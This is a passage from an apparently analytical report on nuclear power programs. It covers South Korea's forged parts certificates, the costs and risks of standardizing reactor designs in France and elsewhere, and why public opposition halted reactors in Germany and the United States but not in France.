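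That April, KHNP received an anonymous tip about fraudulent parts, according to Hobbs, Naser and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the Nuclear Supply Chain*. By November, investigators had established that eight suppliers had forged about 60 quality certificates for 7,682 parts delivered between 2003 and 2012, mostly ordinary items such as fuses, diodes and relays. The authorities said the parts were not critical to safety. KHNP took two reactors, Hanbit 5 and 6, offline to replace their parts, and replaced parts at three other reactors while they kept running.

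The second, more serious discovery concerned control cables, which carry signals to and from safety equipment during an accident. In 2004, KHNP had awarded the contract to a domestic company, JS Cable, on the condition that its cable met the required standard. JS Cable hired a Korean testing firm, which couldn't perform the test that simulates a loss of cooling, so it sent six samples to a laboratory in Canada, where only one passed.

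The companies tried again with improperly prepared samples. Andrews-Speed writes that two of these passed, but only because nobody had exposed them to radiation first. Hobbs and colleagues report that these samples failed too. Either way, KHNP, the customer, now knew that the cable its reactors depended on had not qualified. According to Andrews-Speed, KHNP then helped to defeat its own quality check by instructing KEPCO E&C to make the results acceptable, and KEPCO E&C, the testing firm and JS Cable altered the reports together.

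Another tip-off, in April 2013, exposed the forgery. The regulator ordered KHNP to stop Shin Kori 2 and Shin Wolsong 1. It also told KHNP to keep Shin Kori 1 closed after maintenance and refused to let the newly built Shin Wolsong 2 start, as World Nuclear News' *New component issues idle Korean reactors* reported. Including the two Hanbit reactors, the scandal kept six reactors out of service, four of which had been running. The regulator acted even though the country expected a summer power shortage, with demand of 79,000 megawatts and supply of about 77,000. The first of the stopped reactors received permission to restart in January 2014.

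Investigators then checked the paperwork for the rest of the fleet. They found 277 forgeries among 22,000 test documents at 20 reactors, and 2,010 among 218,000 at eight others, five of them under construction, or about 1% of all the documents. The government announced 100 indictments, including those of a former KHNP chief executive and a KEPCO vice president, according to World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal*. Courts eventually sentenced 68 people to a combined 253 years in prison, as Max Kim reports in *How greed and corruption blew up South Korea's nuclear industry*. They included KHNP's former president, who had bribed a close aide to President Lee Myung-bak, and the aide.

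JS Cable had earned about $18 million from the cable. A parliamentary audit put the cost of the shutdowns at 10 trillion won, or about $9.5 billion, according to The Diplomat's *The Repercussions of South Korea's Pro-Nuclear Energy Policy* (2015). The scandal also delayed Shin Wolsong 2 and two other new reactors. Lambert calculates that South Korea's average construction time would have been 4.8 years without these three reactors.

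### What South Korea reformed

The regulator set up an ombudsman to receive anonymous reports. Legislators amended the nuclear safety law in 2014 to cover the standards of parts, because it had not banned the sale of substandard ones. In December 2014 they added the *Act on the Control and Supervision on Nuclear Power Suppliers, etc* (2014), which requires nuclear companies to open purchasing to competition, check for forged documents and audit their employees' conduct. Executives and certain employees must register their property, and for three years after leaving they may not join a company closely related to their old work.

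Yet the act has the energy ministry supervise all this, even though Andrews-Speed had identified the ministry's involvement in the companies as a root of the problem. The ministry must pass safety findings to the regulator and report to parliament. The act also provides for a council to clean up the industry and promote reactor exports.

The checks still miss counterfeit parts. In October 2025, a member of parliament released audit data showing that 718 bearings at four of KHNP's plants were counterfeit, about a quarter of all its bearings in the highest safety grade. KHNP had checked little more than their dimensions and materials, according to Asia Economy's *One in Four KHNP Nuclear Plant Bearings Found to Be Counterfeit*. The fraud was discovered only after equipment ran at abnormal temperatures.

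France had a problem similar to South Korea's. Areva, then under state control, found irregularities in the manufacturing records of about 400 parts from its Creusot forge, some dating back to 1965. Private ownership doesn't prevent such problems either, since the private Japanese utility TEPCO admitted in 2002 that it had falsified safety records for years. TEPCO's regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Government and industry were similarly close in Japan and South Korea despite the difference in ownership, so that closeness is a more likely cause than ownership.

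### How much ownership explains

State ownership may partly be a result of continued construction, since a government has less reason to keep a reactor company once it has stopped ordering reactors. Lambert counts Canada among the declining countries without a state nuclear company because its government sold its reactor business in 2011. But Canada hadn't completed a new reactor since 1993, so the sale can't have caused the decline.

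State owners can also stop building when policy changes. KHNP's board suspended work on two reactors in July 2017, two months after President Moon took office, and resumed it that autumn. China approved no new commercial reactors from 2016 to 2018, although the same state groups were ready to build them. Private owners may be harder to stop because they can demand compensation. Germany still closed its reactors, agreeing in 2021 to pay its nuclear utilities about €2.4 billion for the phase-out.

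At most, this evidence suggests that owning the utility makes it easier for a government that already wants reactors to build a long series and to finish the ones that go wrong. State ownership isn't required, since Japan's private utilities built quickly for decades with protected markets and regular orders. Even the federally owned TVA gave up on ten of its 17 reactors when it no longer expected to need the power.

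## What did building one standard reactor design gain, and what did it risk?

TVA's engineers had to learn four companies' designs, while EDF's engineers built nearly the same plant over and over. This repetition may explain some of the apparent effect of ownership, since a utility can order the same plant ten times without a state owner. The drawback is that any fault in the design affects every plant.

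### What each country chose to build

In 1970, France gave up the gas-cooled reactors it had developed itself. EDF first ordered both main types of American light-water reactor, but by 1976 it had settled on Westinghouse's pressurized water reactor (Grubler 2009, *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*). It then built 58 of them in six successive series and resisted changes within each series. Marcel Boiteux, who led EDF for much of this period, recalled telling engineers who had a good idea to "put it on file, this will be for the next series".

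South Korea started with reactors from American, Canadian and French suppliers. Under the plan it adopted in 1984, its engineers then designed the 1,000-megawatt OPR-1000 with a foreign supplier whose contract required it to hand over the technology. The larger APR-1400 followed. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Unlocking Reductions in the Construction Costs of Nuclear* (2020), the South Korean regulator approved the APR-1400 as a standard design in 2002, after the utility had answered about 2,100 questions during a preliminary review. The approval was valid for ten years, so the regulator didn't have to examine the standard parts again for each new plant.

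China took longer to settle on a design. In 2000 it had eight reactors under construction at four sites, with Chinese, French, Canadian and Russian vendors. *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program* attributes this mix partly to financing constraints. China then built a long series of the CPR-1000, its own adaptation of a French design, but also imported American, French and Russian models. It has never standardized as strictly as France, but it builds enough reactors to run several long series at once.

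Germany standardized late, in 1982, when the Siemens subsidiary Kraftwerk Union began building three nearly identical plants that it called the Konvoi, or convoy. Each took about five to six years to build, while the average German reactor connected to the grid between 1983 and 1988 took nearly nine. The three plants, Emsland, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim II, were the last reactors that Germany built and also the last that it closed.

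American utilities each chose their own plant. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) sorts 99 American reactors into 14 models and France's 58 into six. This count understates the difference, because it defines a model by its cooling system and containment building, and American utilities hired various architect-engineers to design the rest of the plant. The most common American model, a Westinghouse reactor with four cooling loops, was built 21 times, more than any French model, but the plants around those reactors differed. In the 1970s a group of utilities agreed to share a complete plant design, called SNUPPS, but they finished only two plants, Callaway and Wolf Creek.

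### Where the savings should come from

Some of the work on a new design has to be done only once. Engineers produce the drawings, the regulator reviews them, and suppliers prove that they can make the parts to the required standard. A second plant of the same design can reuse nearly all of this work. Bulk orders and experienced crews bring further gains.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency estimates that building a second reactor on the same site costs about 15% less than the first, and that building a standard design in series saves 15–20% of the overnight cost. A country needs more than six units to get the full benefit. In South Korea, construction time fell from 75 months for the first pair of a series to 53 months for the second pair. The agency expects much of the saving to disappear when the units are in different countries, whose regulators may demand different versions.

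These estimates come from an agency whose purpose is partly to help its members develop nuclear power, and it took the percentages from a report it had published 20 years earlier. Testing them requires comparing many reactors while allowing for size, when they were built and each country's circumstances.

### Measuring how standardized a program is

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel measure standardization with a concentration index, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index or HHI, which economists normally use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. For each reactor, they look at all the reactors under construction in the country when work on it began. They work out each model's share of the total, square the shares and add them up:

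HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_M²

Here s₁ is the share of the first model, s₂ the share of the second, and M the number of models. Suppose a country is building ten reactors, eight of model A and two of model B. The index is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. It would be 0.5 with five of each model, and 0.1 if all ten reactors were different models. China's eight reactors in 2000, two from each of four vendors, give an index of 0.25.

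An index of 1 means that a country is building only one reactor model, whether it has one reactor under construction or 20. The analysis allows for this by including the number of reactors under construction as a separate variable.

### What the French and American costs show

The main part of the study uses 128 observations of overnight cost from France and the United States. The French audit office published costs only for pairs of reactors, so each French pair counts as one observation.

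The effect of construction time on cost is hard to isolate. Delays raise costs, but a utility can also spend more to finish sooner, and an awkward site may make a plant both slow and expensive. The study therefore uses expected electricity demand to isolate the effect of time. A utility that expects demand to grow quickly has a reason to hurry, and the study assumes that this expectation doesn't affect cost in any other way. That assumption could fail if, for example, a booming economy also made good welders harder to find, though the study does control for labor and cement prices.

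In the main model, a 10% longer construction time raises the overnight cost, which excludes interest, by about 20%. The increase falls to about 11% when the model includes a measure of nuclear patents, so its exact size is uncertain.

In the best-known result, an architect-engineer's second reactor of a given model costs 12.4% less on average than its first, other things being equal. Neither another architect-engineer's experience with the same model nor the firm's own experience with other models brought a significant saving. This helps explain why building 21 similar Westinghouse reactors did so little to reduce American costs. By the study's count, the architect-engineer of an average French reactor had already completed about nine of the same model, compared with about two in the United States.

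The figure of 12.4% is more precise than the evidence allows. The paper estimates that costs fall by 0.124% when experience grows by 1%, and multiplies this by 100 to get the effect of a doubling. Applied strictly, its formula gives a saving of about 8% for a doubling. An appendix uses a different formula for experience, which implies a saving of about 14% for the second unit. A saving of roughly a tenth is a fair summary.

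Costs were also about 23% lower when the utility acted as its own architect-engineer. Because EDF always did this, the estimate must come from differences among American plants. It conflicts with the earlier American finding that costs were higher in such cases, and it has the same weakness, since capable utilities may have been more likely to take on the job.

One study found that each reactor took longer to build when a country was building many different models at once. It suggests that this was because regulators had more designs to assess and suppliers had more kinds of parts to make. It found no significant direct effect of variety on cost, but argues that variety raises costs indirectly by causing delays.

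That last step is weaker than the paper suggests. One of its checks allows costs in each country to follow a separate trend over time. Standardization still shortens construction in this check, but it also directly raises costs by more than the shorter construction saves. The paper describes its results as unchanged, which is true of construction time and of the saving on repeated plants, but not of the index's effect on cost.

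Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015) published a revised version of the 2013 working paper in *Energy Policy*. Its main conclusions are still that repeated plants are cheaper only with the same architect-engineer, that less variety among reactors speeds construction, and that innovation has raised costs. The abstract no longer calls the study the first comparison of French and American costs, and it gives no percentages. All the estimates here come from the working paper.

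### How much standardization explains

A wider test of the result on construction time covered 286 reactors in France, the United States, Canada, South Korea, Japan and Britain, but none in Germany or China. The averages below come from the 2013 paper.

| Country | Average HHI | Average construction time |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.861 | 8.63 years |
| South Korea | 0.672 | 4.90 years |
| France | 0.472 | 6.45 years |
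| Canada | 0.361 | 7.07 years |
| Japan | 0.341 | 4.10 years |
| United States | 0.152 | 9.27 years |

Two estimates of the standardization index's effect on the logarithm of construction time are -0.291 and -0.472. France scores 0.472 on the index and the United States 0.152, a gap of 0.32. Multiplying that gap by the first coefficient, -0.291, gives -0.093, or a construction time about 9% shorter. The second coefficient gives a reduction of about 14%. By this calculation, if the United States had been as standardized as France, its average reactor would have taken around 8.0 to 8.4 years to build instead of 9.27.

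French reactors took 30% less time to build than American ones. Standardization would account for between a quarter and two fifths of that difference, so most of it would be due to other causes.

This calculation is only an illustration. The paper's method removes permanent differences between countries, so the coefficients describe what happened when a country became more or less standardized over time. Applying them to a gap between two countries assumes the same relationship holds between countries. The averages also combine decades in which reactor sizes, safety rules and much else changed.

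Britain is a reason not to rely on the index, because it has the highest score of the six countries and nearly the slowest construction. Part of the explanation may be that reactors with the same model name can differ greatly. Competing British consortia, for example, built three versions of the gas-cooled reactor. But Britain had also committed itself to a difficult design, which stayed difficult even after it had been built repeatedly. Japan, by contrast, was less standardized than France but built its reactors in under two thirds of the time.

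Accidents affected construction times at least as much as standardization did. In the six-country model, American reactors took about 55% longer to build after Three Mile Island, and reactors elsewhere took about 15% longer. Chernobyl added a further 21–24%. The estimates are smaller in the French and American model, where Three Mile Island added 31% in the United States and had no significant effect in France, and Chernobyl added about 6% in both countries. These estimates could include the effects of anything else that slowed construction at about the same time, so the differences between the two models are not surprising.

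### Did costs rise in standardized France?

Grubler found that the last French reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the first, after adjusting for inflation, even though any savings from repetition should have been clearest in the French program. He concluded that large, complex technologies may become more expensive with experience, which he calls "negative learning".

EDF had never published costs for individual reactors, so Grubler estimated them from its total construction spending each year and the dates when each reactor was being built. He assumed that spending on a plant starts low, peaks in the middle and falls again, and used this pattern to divide each year's total among the reactors under construction. He tried 24 combinations of data and assumptions, and the cost increase was always between 3 and 4.2 times. The method works worst for the end of the program, when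 costs appear highest, because there were too few reactors then to give a reliable figure for each year.

In 2012 the French audit office published the actual costs, and *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) used them to check Grubler's estimates. It found that his figures for the early reactors were accurate, but those for the later ones were much too high. It put the increase in costs at a factor of 1.5.

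The table combines Grubler's construction times with the average of the audited costs for each series, in 2010 euros.

| Series | Reactors | Size (MW) | Construction time | Overnight cost per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 63 months | €874 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 65 months | €1,066 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 67 months | €1,124 |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 78 months | €1,276 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 90 months | €1,219 |
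| N4 | 4 | 1,450 | 126 months | €1,443 |

The factor of 1.5 somewhat understates the rise in cost, because it compares the first pair, at Fessenheim, with the last, at Civaux. The other N4 pair, at Chooz, cost almost twice as much as Fessenheim. Comparing the averages of the first and last series gives a factor of about 1.65. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, who added engineering costs supplied by EDF, report a rise from €920 per kilowatt at Tricastin 3 and 4 to €2,200 at Chooz, a factor of 2.4. But the 2012 paper lists the same Tricastin reactors at €1,247 per kilowatt, so the French figures are not settled, even between papers that share an author.

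Grubler's totals also include interest during construction, while the audited costs do not. The N4 reactors took twice as long to build as the first series, which at an interest rate of 7% would raise their relative cost by about another fifth. This explains only part of the disagreement. The real increase was probably between 1.5 and 2.5 times, well below Grubler's estimate and far below the American increase.

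The two sides agree on more than this suggests, because Grubler blames the increase on EDF gradually abandoning standardization, not on standardization itself. EDF wanted bigger reactors, the equipment makers wanted more French parts, and the CEA, the state research body, wanted its own French design. This led to the N4, whose new digital control system and other novelties caused years of trouble. France had also ordered more reactors than it needed, so in the 1980s it stretched out the remaining work to keep the factories busy.

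The audited costs partly support this account. Cost per kilowatt rose with each increase in reactor size, though bigger reactors were supposed to be cheaper. But Grubler also points to the change from P4 to P'4, when EDF replaced more of the Westinghouse design with French engineering. The P'4 reactors took a year longer to build, but their average overnight cost was slightly lower.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that costs fell as EDF built more reactors of the same type. The N4 pair at Civaux, for example, cost 23% less than the earlier pair at Chooz. The evidence across the whole fleet is weaker. Costs within the CP1 series ranged from €822 to €1,247 per kilowatt with no steady decline, and costs rose slightly over the CP0 series.

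The statistics are also fragile. There are only 29 pairs, and size, experience and construction time increased together, so an ordinary regression couldn't separate their effects. Clear results emerged only after the variables were combined into a smaller number of composite ones. If those results are right, each completed reactor raised the cost of the next by about 1.2%, but this increase almost disappeared if the next reactor was of the same size and type. Standardization in France would then have kept costs level within a series, without reducing them much.

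Studies disagree on whether larger reactors cost more per megawatt. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that they do, while Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, who included American data, found that they cost less. In France, larger reactors were also newer designs, so it is nearly impossible to tell whether the size or the new design made them expensive.

Safety improvements may also have raised costs. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque report that French reactors with fewer unplanned shutdowns tended to be more expensive. Grubler accepts that the later designs were safer but thinks this explains little of the cost increase, because safety was not the main reason for changing them. Later plants within a series also tended to run more reliably than earlier ones, so repetition seems to have helped with reliability as well as cost.

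### When every plant has the same fault

Suppose a country has 50 reactors, and any design has a 2% chance each year of revealing a fault that requires a year-long shutdown. If all 50 have different designs, the country will lose about one reactor in a typical year and will almost never lose more than five. If they share one design, it will usually lose none, but in one year out of 50 it will lose them all. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the shared design is riskier because a power grid that can easily cover for one missing reactor can't cover for 50.

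France came close to the second case. In late 2021, EDF inspected Civaux 1 and found cracks near welds in the pipes of an emergency system that injects water into the reactor if normal cooling fails. The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under tension slowly cracks where it touches hot water. EDF shut down all four reactors of Civaux 1's design, the N4, and then found similar cracks at Penly 1, which has a different design, the P'4. By the spring of 2022, 12 of EDF's 56 reactors were out of service because of known or suspected corrosion.

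EDF's nuclear output in France fell from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, the lowest since 1988. France became a net importer of electricity that year for the first time in over four decades, while Europe was already short of Russian gas. Corrosion caused only part of the 82 terawatt-hour loss, because EDF was also catching up on maintenance it had postponed during the pandemic.

EDF judged the 16 reactors of the N4 and P'4 series to be the most vulnerable to the cracks, mainly because of their pipe layout. The older 900-megawatt reactors, which were closer to the Westinghouse original, were much less susceptible. The changes that ended France's strict standardization therefore seem to have introduced the weakness, while the differences between the series kept it from affecting all 56 reactors.

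EDF's reactors had shared other faults before this one. Grubler mentions costly repairs to reactor lids across whole series, and a 1998 leak that revealed a flaw in the N4's piping. Hot and cold water met where the temperature difference strained the metal, and EDF had to redesign the piping. Despite such repairs, average operating costs stayed flat from 1984 to 1998. A common design makes a fault easier to deal with once someone has found it in one reactor. EDF knew where to look for corrosion in the other reactors and could use the same replacement pipes in many of them. An American utility with a one-off plant might have to work out its own repair, but other plants could keep running.

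### Try several designs first?

A country that standardizes also has to choose a design, and it may choose badly. David and Rothwell (1996), in *Standardization, diversity and learning*, describe a trade-off between learning to build one plant well by building it repeatedly and learning which plant is worth repeating by building different ones. Their argument gives a reason to have some variety early on, although they blame the lack of standardization for the enormous increase in American costs.

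Suppose a country wants 20 reactors and has two possible designs. One will cost $4 billion per reactor and the other $6 billion, but nobody knows which. If the country picks a design at random and builds all 20, it will pay $100 billion on average. If it builds one of each and then repeats the cheaper one 18 times, it will pay $82 billion. The trial takes several years, though, and is worth less if the country only wants a few reactors or can learn from someone else's trial.

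France had tried gas-cooled, heavy-water and light-water reactors before it launched its main program. It could also learn from American experience, and it modeled its first big series on plants at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania and North Anna in Virginia. South Korea had American, Canadian and French reactors to compare before it settled on its own standard design. The United States did much of the experimenting that both countries relied on, but it never went on to build a long series of one design itself.

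Britain committed to the type of gas-cooled reactor used at Dungeness B before any full-scale plant of that type had run. A few years of trials would have delayed the program but might have kept Britain from building more reactors of the same design.

Using four vendors gave China working examples of several designs, and it adapted the French one for its first large wave of construction. In 2000 the variety had looked like a waste of effort, and financing had influenced the choice of vendors as much as any plan to experiment.

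## Why did public opposition stop reactors in some countries and not in others?

Most accounts attribute Germany's decision to close its last three reactors to public opposition. Those reactors were among the quickest Germany had ever built, so their design and construction record don't explain the decision. People in France and South Korea also worried about nuclear accidents, but most reactors there kept running.

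In the spring of 1986, fallout from Chernobyl reached both banks of the Rhine. In the German town of Kehl, the authorities kept children off the grass, and nobody ate the local lettuces. Across the bridge in Strasbourg, French officials declared similar lettuces harmless. Koopmans and Duyvendak retell this story in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* and count the anti-nuclear protests reported in one national newspaper per country. Protest surged in Germany after the accident. In France, the number of protests rose slightly, and the number of participants hardly changed.

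Governments reacted just as differently to Fukushima. Within four months, the German parliament had voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. China stopped approving new reactors but started again the following year. The American regulator licensed Vogtle 3 and 4 in February 2012, less than a year after the accident.

### What people thought before and after the accidents

The Eurobarometer, a regular poll by the European Commission, asked people whether nuclear power was worthwhile or its risks were unacceptable. In 1978, opponents led by 2 percentage points in France and 11 in West Germany. In 1987, the year after Chernobyl, opponents led by 19 points in West Germany, while supporters led by 3 in France. The poll didn't cover the other three countries. In the United States, the two sides were about even in the mid-1980s (Bisconti, 2025, *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion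 Survey*).

Opinion polls after Fukushima covered all five countries. The Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun surveyed seven countries in May 2011, two months after the accident. The first two columns of figures below come from Kyodo News' *Opposition to nuclear power grows after Fukushima disaster* (2011), and the third comes from Asahi Shimbun's *Survey finds wide gulf in global opinion on nuclear power*. The last column shows the change in favorable views in a separate WIN-Gallup poll, as calculated in Yamamura's *Effect of transparency on changing views regarding nuclear energy* (2011).

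| Country | Opposed nuclear power before Fukushima | Opposed it in May 2011 | Opposed new reactors in May 2011 | Change in favorable views (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 56% | 81% | not reported | -8 |
| South Korea | 27% | 45% | 64% | -1 |
| China | 36% | 48% | 52% | -13 |
| France | not reported | 44% | 68% | -8 |
| United States | not reported | 31% | 47% | -6 |

The WIN-Gallup and Asahi polls differ widely on South Korea. About two weeks after the Fukushima accident, WIN-Gallup asked people for both their current and their earlier opinions, and they may not have remembered the earlier ones well. Ipsos (2011) found that 66% of South Korean opponents had recently become opponents because of Fukushima, which fits the larger change in the Asahi survey. The drop in American support was either small or brief. Gallup's *Americans Still Favor Nuclear Power a Year After Fukushima*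 (2012) put support at 57% both just before the accident and a year later.

GlobeScan's *Opposition to nuclear energy grows* (2011) suggests that Germans were more likely than the French to want existing reactors closed. Between 2005 and 2011, opposition to building new reactors rose by 17 points in both countries, to 90% in Germany and 83% in France. But 52% of Germans wanted to close existing plants as soon as possible, twice as many as in 2005, compared with about 25% of the French. Most French people wanted to keep their existing reactors and build no more. GlobeScan treats the United States as an exception because support for new reactors held steady there at about 40%. Yet by the measure GlobeScan uses for the other countries, American opposition to new reactors also rose, from 49% to 58%, as fewer people were undecided.

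Support has since recovered in much of the world. In a recent poll of almost 32,000 people in 31 countries, 46% supported nuclear energy and 23% opposed it, according to World Nuclear News' *Poll finds global public support for nuclear remains high*. In China, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than three to one, and the French were about as willing to subsidize new reactors as large solar and onshore wind projects. In the 2023 round of the same poll, 82% of South Koreans wanted to keep using nuclear power, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Radiant Group Survey of Over 20,000 People in 20 Countries*.

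Bisconti found 72% of Americans in favor of nuclear energy in 2025, and Bisconti Research (2026) reports a further rise. *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (ANS Nuclear Cafe, 2025) notes that other pollsters' results differ, sometimes widely. In Germany, a poll for the broadcaster ARD in April 2023, the week the last three reactors closed, found that 59% thought the nuclear exit was wrong and 34% thought it was right.

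### Worry, trust and the power to block

Neither fear of an accident nor trust in the technology predicts a country's nuclear policy very well. In the Asahi survey, 82% of South Koreans worried about a major accident in their own country, compared with 61% of Americans, and Germans' level of worry was not unusual. More than 70% of both Germans and South Koreans thought nuclear power would always carry an uncontrollable risk, while most Americans and Chinese thought the right technology and controls could make it safe. The French tended to support nuclear power despite distrusting its safety.

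Many people accept a risk that worries them. According to Radiant Energy Group's *Public Attitudes toward Clean Energy (PACE) 2023*, 79% of respondents in 20 countries had some concern about nuclear safety, but more of them supported nuclear power (40%) than opposed it (33%).

Trust in the regulator is distinct from trust in the technology. A South Korean who learned about the forged cable certificates in 2013 could still believe that a well-made reactor is safe but doubt that officials would notice a badly made one. There is less comparable evidence on trust in regulators. Yamamura found that favorable views fell less after Fukushima in countries whose governments publish economic and other data more often. An extra point on the transparency index, which averages about 5, was associated with a fall about two points smaller. But publishing data regularly is only loosely related to running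 a trustworthy nuclear regulator, and the result is weak once the analysis accounts for people's earlier views.

People who distrust both the reactors and the regulator still need a way to stop construction. In 2014, residents of Samcheok, on South Korea's east coast, held their own referendum on a planned nuclear plant, and about 85% voted against it. The national government said the vote had no legal force. In the United States, one county helped keep a finished plant from opening.

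### Open states, closed states and lawsuits

*Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) presents the best-known theory of opponents' power to block reactors. It compares France, West Germany, Sweden and the United States by how easily outsiders can influence a policy while the government is making it and how well the state can then carry it out.

| | Strong at carrying out policy | Weak at carrying out policy |
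|---|---|---|
| **Open to outsiders** | Sweden | United States |
| **Closed to outsiders** | France | West Germany |

Activists' chances of stopping reactors depend more on whether the state can carry out its plans than on how open it is to outside influence. Openness can be expected to affect their tactics, with activists working through parties, hearings and courts in an open state and marching and occupying building sites in a closed one. France could ignore protesters and keep building. West Germany also tried to shut them out, but its state governments handled licensing and its courts could suspend construction, so the conflict ended in stalemate. American opponents could use hearings as well as courts and state governments, and the result was much the same.

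The predictions about tactics haven't held up well. Boyle (1998), in *Political Frames and Legal Activity*, studied anti-nuclear lawsuits of the 1970s in the same four countries. Activists sued about as much in France, a supposedly closed state, as in the United States and West Germany, and much less in Sweden, a supposedly open one. Hilson's argument in *Critiquing Kitschelt* that the mistake about France invalidates the whole framework seems too harsh. French activists went to court more than Kitschelt expected, but their lawsuits didn't change national policy, which is what one would expect of a state that is good at carrying out its plans.

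Boyle found that lawsuits were critical in changing national policy only in Germany. Lawsuits seldom won outright. Kitschelt notes that, up to 1986, no appeals court in Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a reactor's license. But a lawsuit could matter just by delaying a reactor. Courts halted work at Brokdorf, northwest of Hamburg, for about four years between 1976 and 1981, partly because nobody had a convincing plan for the waste. In 1988 Germany's highest administrative court struck down the first construction permit for Mülheim-Kärlich, a reactor near Koblenz. The reactor had run for little more than a year and never restarted.

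### Why American utilities couldn't rely on Washington

A utility spends billions on a reactor before it sells any electricity, and it can't move the plant or use it for anything else, so it needs to believe that the government won't change the rules halfway through. *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries* (Delmas and Heiman, 2001) argues that the American government lost the ability to promise this credibly in the 1970s, while the French government kept it.

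A simple model from political science places nuclear policies on a scale from 0, the friendliest to the industry, to 10, the most hostile. In this example, Congress prefers 2 and won't bother to intervene against anything between 1 and 3. The nuclear agency sets its rules at 1. A hostile court can push the policy to 3 but no further, because Congress would overturn a ruling that went higher.

Then environmental groups become active. Congress moves to 5 and, because its members now disagree, tolerates any policy between 3 and 7. The same court can now push the policy to 7. The policy has moved four points although Congress moved three, because a divided Congress gives the courts more freedom to change policy. In the French version of the model, the president and ministries decide what is acceptable, parliament follows them out of party discipline, and the courts have no effect.

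Much of the American history fits this pattern. In 1971, opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a ruling that the Atomic Energy Commission had to examine the environmental effects of reactors properly. The commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up. A single joint committee of Congress had overseen the industry, but by early 1977 more than a dozen committees had some influence over it. Six states adopted moratoria on new reactors. The Supreme Court accepted that states could do this for economic reasons but not for safety reasons.

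State price regulators added to the uncertainty. In Louisiana, they found that Gulf States Utilities had been imprudent to resume building its River Bend reactor in 1979, an investment of $1.4 billion, when a coal plant would have been cheaper. The state's supreme court accepted that the regulators could judge the decision by what turned out to be best.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the federal regulator began to require emergency plans for the area around each plant, which gave local governments another way to intervene. Suffolk County, on Long Island, decided in 1983 that it could not evacuate people safely if there was an accident at the Shoreham plant, and refused to take part in the planning. New York State backed the county. The regulator licensed Shoreham in 1989, but by then the owner had agreed to give it up.

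Delmas and Heiman can't separate the effect of politics from that of falling electricity demand, which they agree also hurt the industry. They write that French activists brought few if any lawsuits, but Boyle's study contradicts this. The United States had the same constitution in the 1960s, when utilities were ordering dozens of reactors. Divided government became a problem for the industry only once the industry faced organized opposition.

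Divided government also protects reactors that are already running, because nobody has the power to close them all. Three times in the 1980s, Maine voters rejected proposals to shut the state's only nuclear plant. Voters in Sacramento were able to close the Rancho Seco reactor in 1989 because their city's public utility district owned it.

### How German opponents got into government

In February 1975, protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a wine-growing village near the French border. Police removed them, but thousands returned and stayed for months. A court suspended construction. A higher court later allowed it, but the state government shelved the project in 1983. French activists had joined the occupation. Koopmans and Duyvendak write that in the early 1970s the French movement had served as an example to the Germans across the Rhine.

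West German opponents of nuclear power helped to found the Green Party in 1980, and it entered the national parliament three years later. When the Chernobyl accident happened, they were already campaigning against a plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria that would have reprocessed used reactor fuel. About 80,000 people had demonstrated there less than a month before. The Social Democrats, the largest opposition party, had opposed Wackersdorf since 1984, and in the autumn of 1986 they called for a nuclear exit within ten years. Federalism also helped the opponents, because several state and local governments closed playgrounds and banned fresh vegetables even though the national government said that the fallout posed no acute danger to health.

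Germany's Social Democrats and Greens won power together in 1998 and passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. In 2010, the coalition led by Chancellor Angela Merkel, a conservative, extended the reactors' operating lives. She suspended that extension three days after the Fukushima accident began in 2011, and the oldest reactors soon shut down. Baden-Württemberg, a state the conservatives had governed since 1953, was due to vote two weeks after the suspension. The conservatives still lost, and the state became the first in Germany with a Green premier.

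German reactors had not become more dangerous in the meantime. In May 2011, the government's reactor safety commission reported that they were better protected against floods and power failures than Fukushima Daiichi had been. A separate ethics commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade, and on June 30 parliament voted 513 to 79 for the phase-out. Defending the reactors had become politically risky for the governing party, which needed votes in the center, and it could return to the Greens' earlier phase-out law.

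By 2023, most Germans opposed the reactor closures, but stopping them now required changing a law that nearly every party had supported. The utilities had also planned for the closures and agreed on compensation. During the energy crisis, the government, which included the Greens, kept the last reactors running for only three and a half extra months.

### Does losing change people's minds?

Koopmans and Duyvendak argue that public opinion mostly follows what happens to nuclear power rather than deciding it. The public came to see nuclear power as a problem where opponents managed to slow construction, and got used to it where opponents failed.

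The evidence comes from eight West European countries. By 1988, nuclear plants supplied 70% of France's electricity, compared with the 68% the government had planned in 1974. West Germany had planned 47% and reached 34%. In 1978, public opinion was slightly against nuclear power in France and in favor of it in Italy and Denmark. By 1987, opinion had reversed in all three countries. France had kept building, while the Danish and Italian programs had stalled.

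Anti-nuclear protests seem to draw the most people when they have partly succeeded, as in West Germany. Between 1975 and 1989, protests drew a total of about 26,000 participants per million inhabitants in West Germany, 15,000 in the Netherlands and 9,000 in France. Dutch protesters had already blocked the new plants they cared about most, and French protesters had little hope left.

However, two opinion polls nine years apart can't establish whether opinion or policy changed first. Italian voters rejected nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987, before the government closed the country's plants for good, so opinion helped decide policy there. French opposition to new reactors also grew between 2005 and 2011, even though the movement had won little. The argument works better for explaining why French opponents gave up in the 1980s than as a general rule.

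### What politicians wanted

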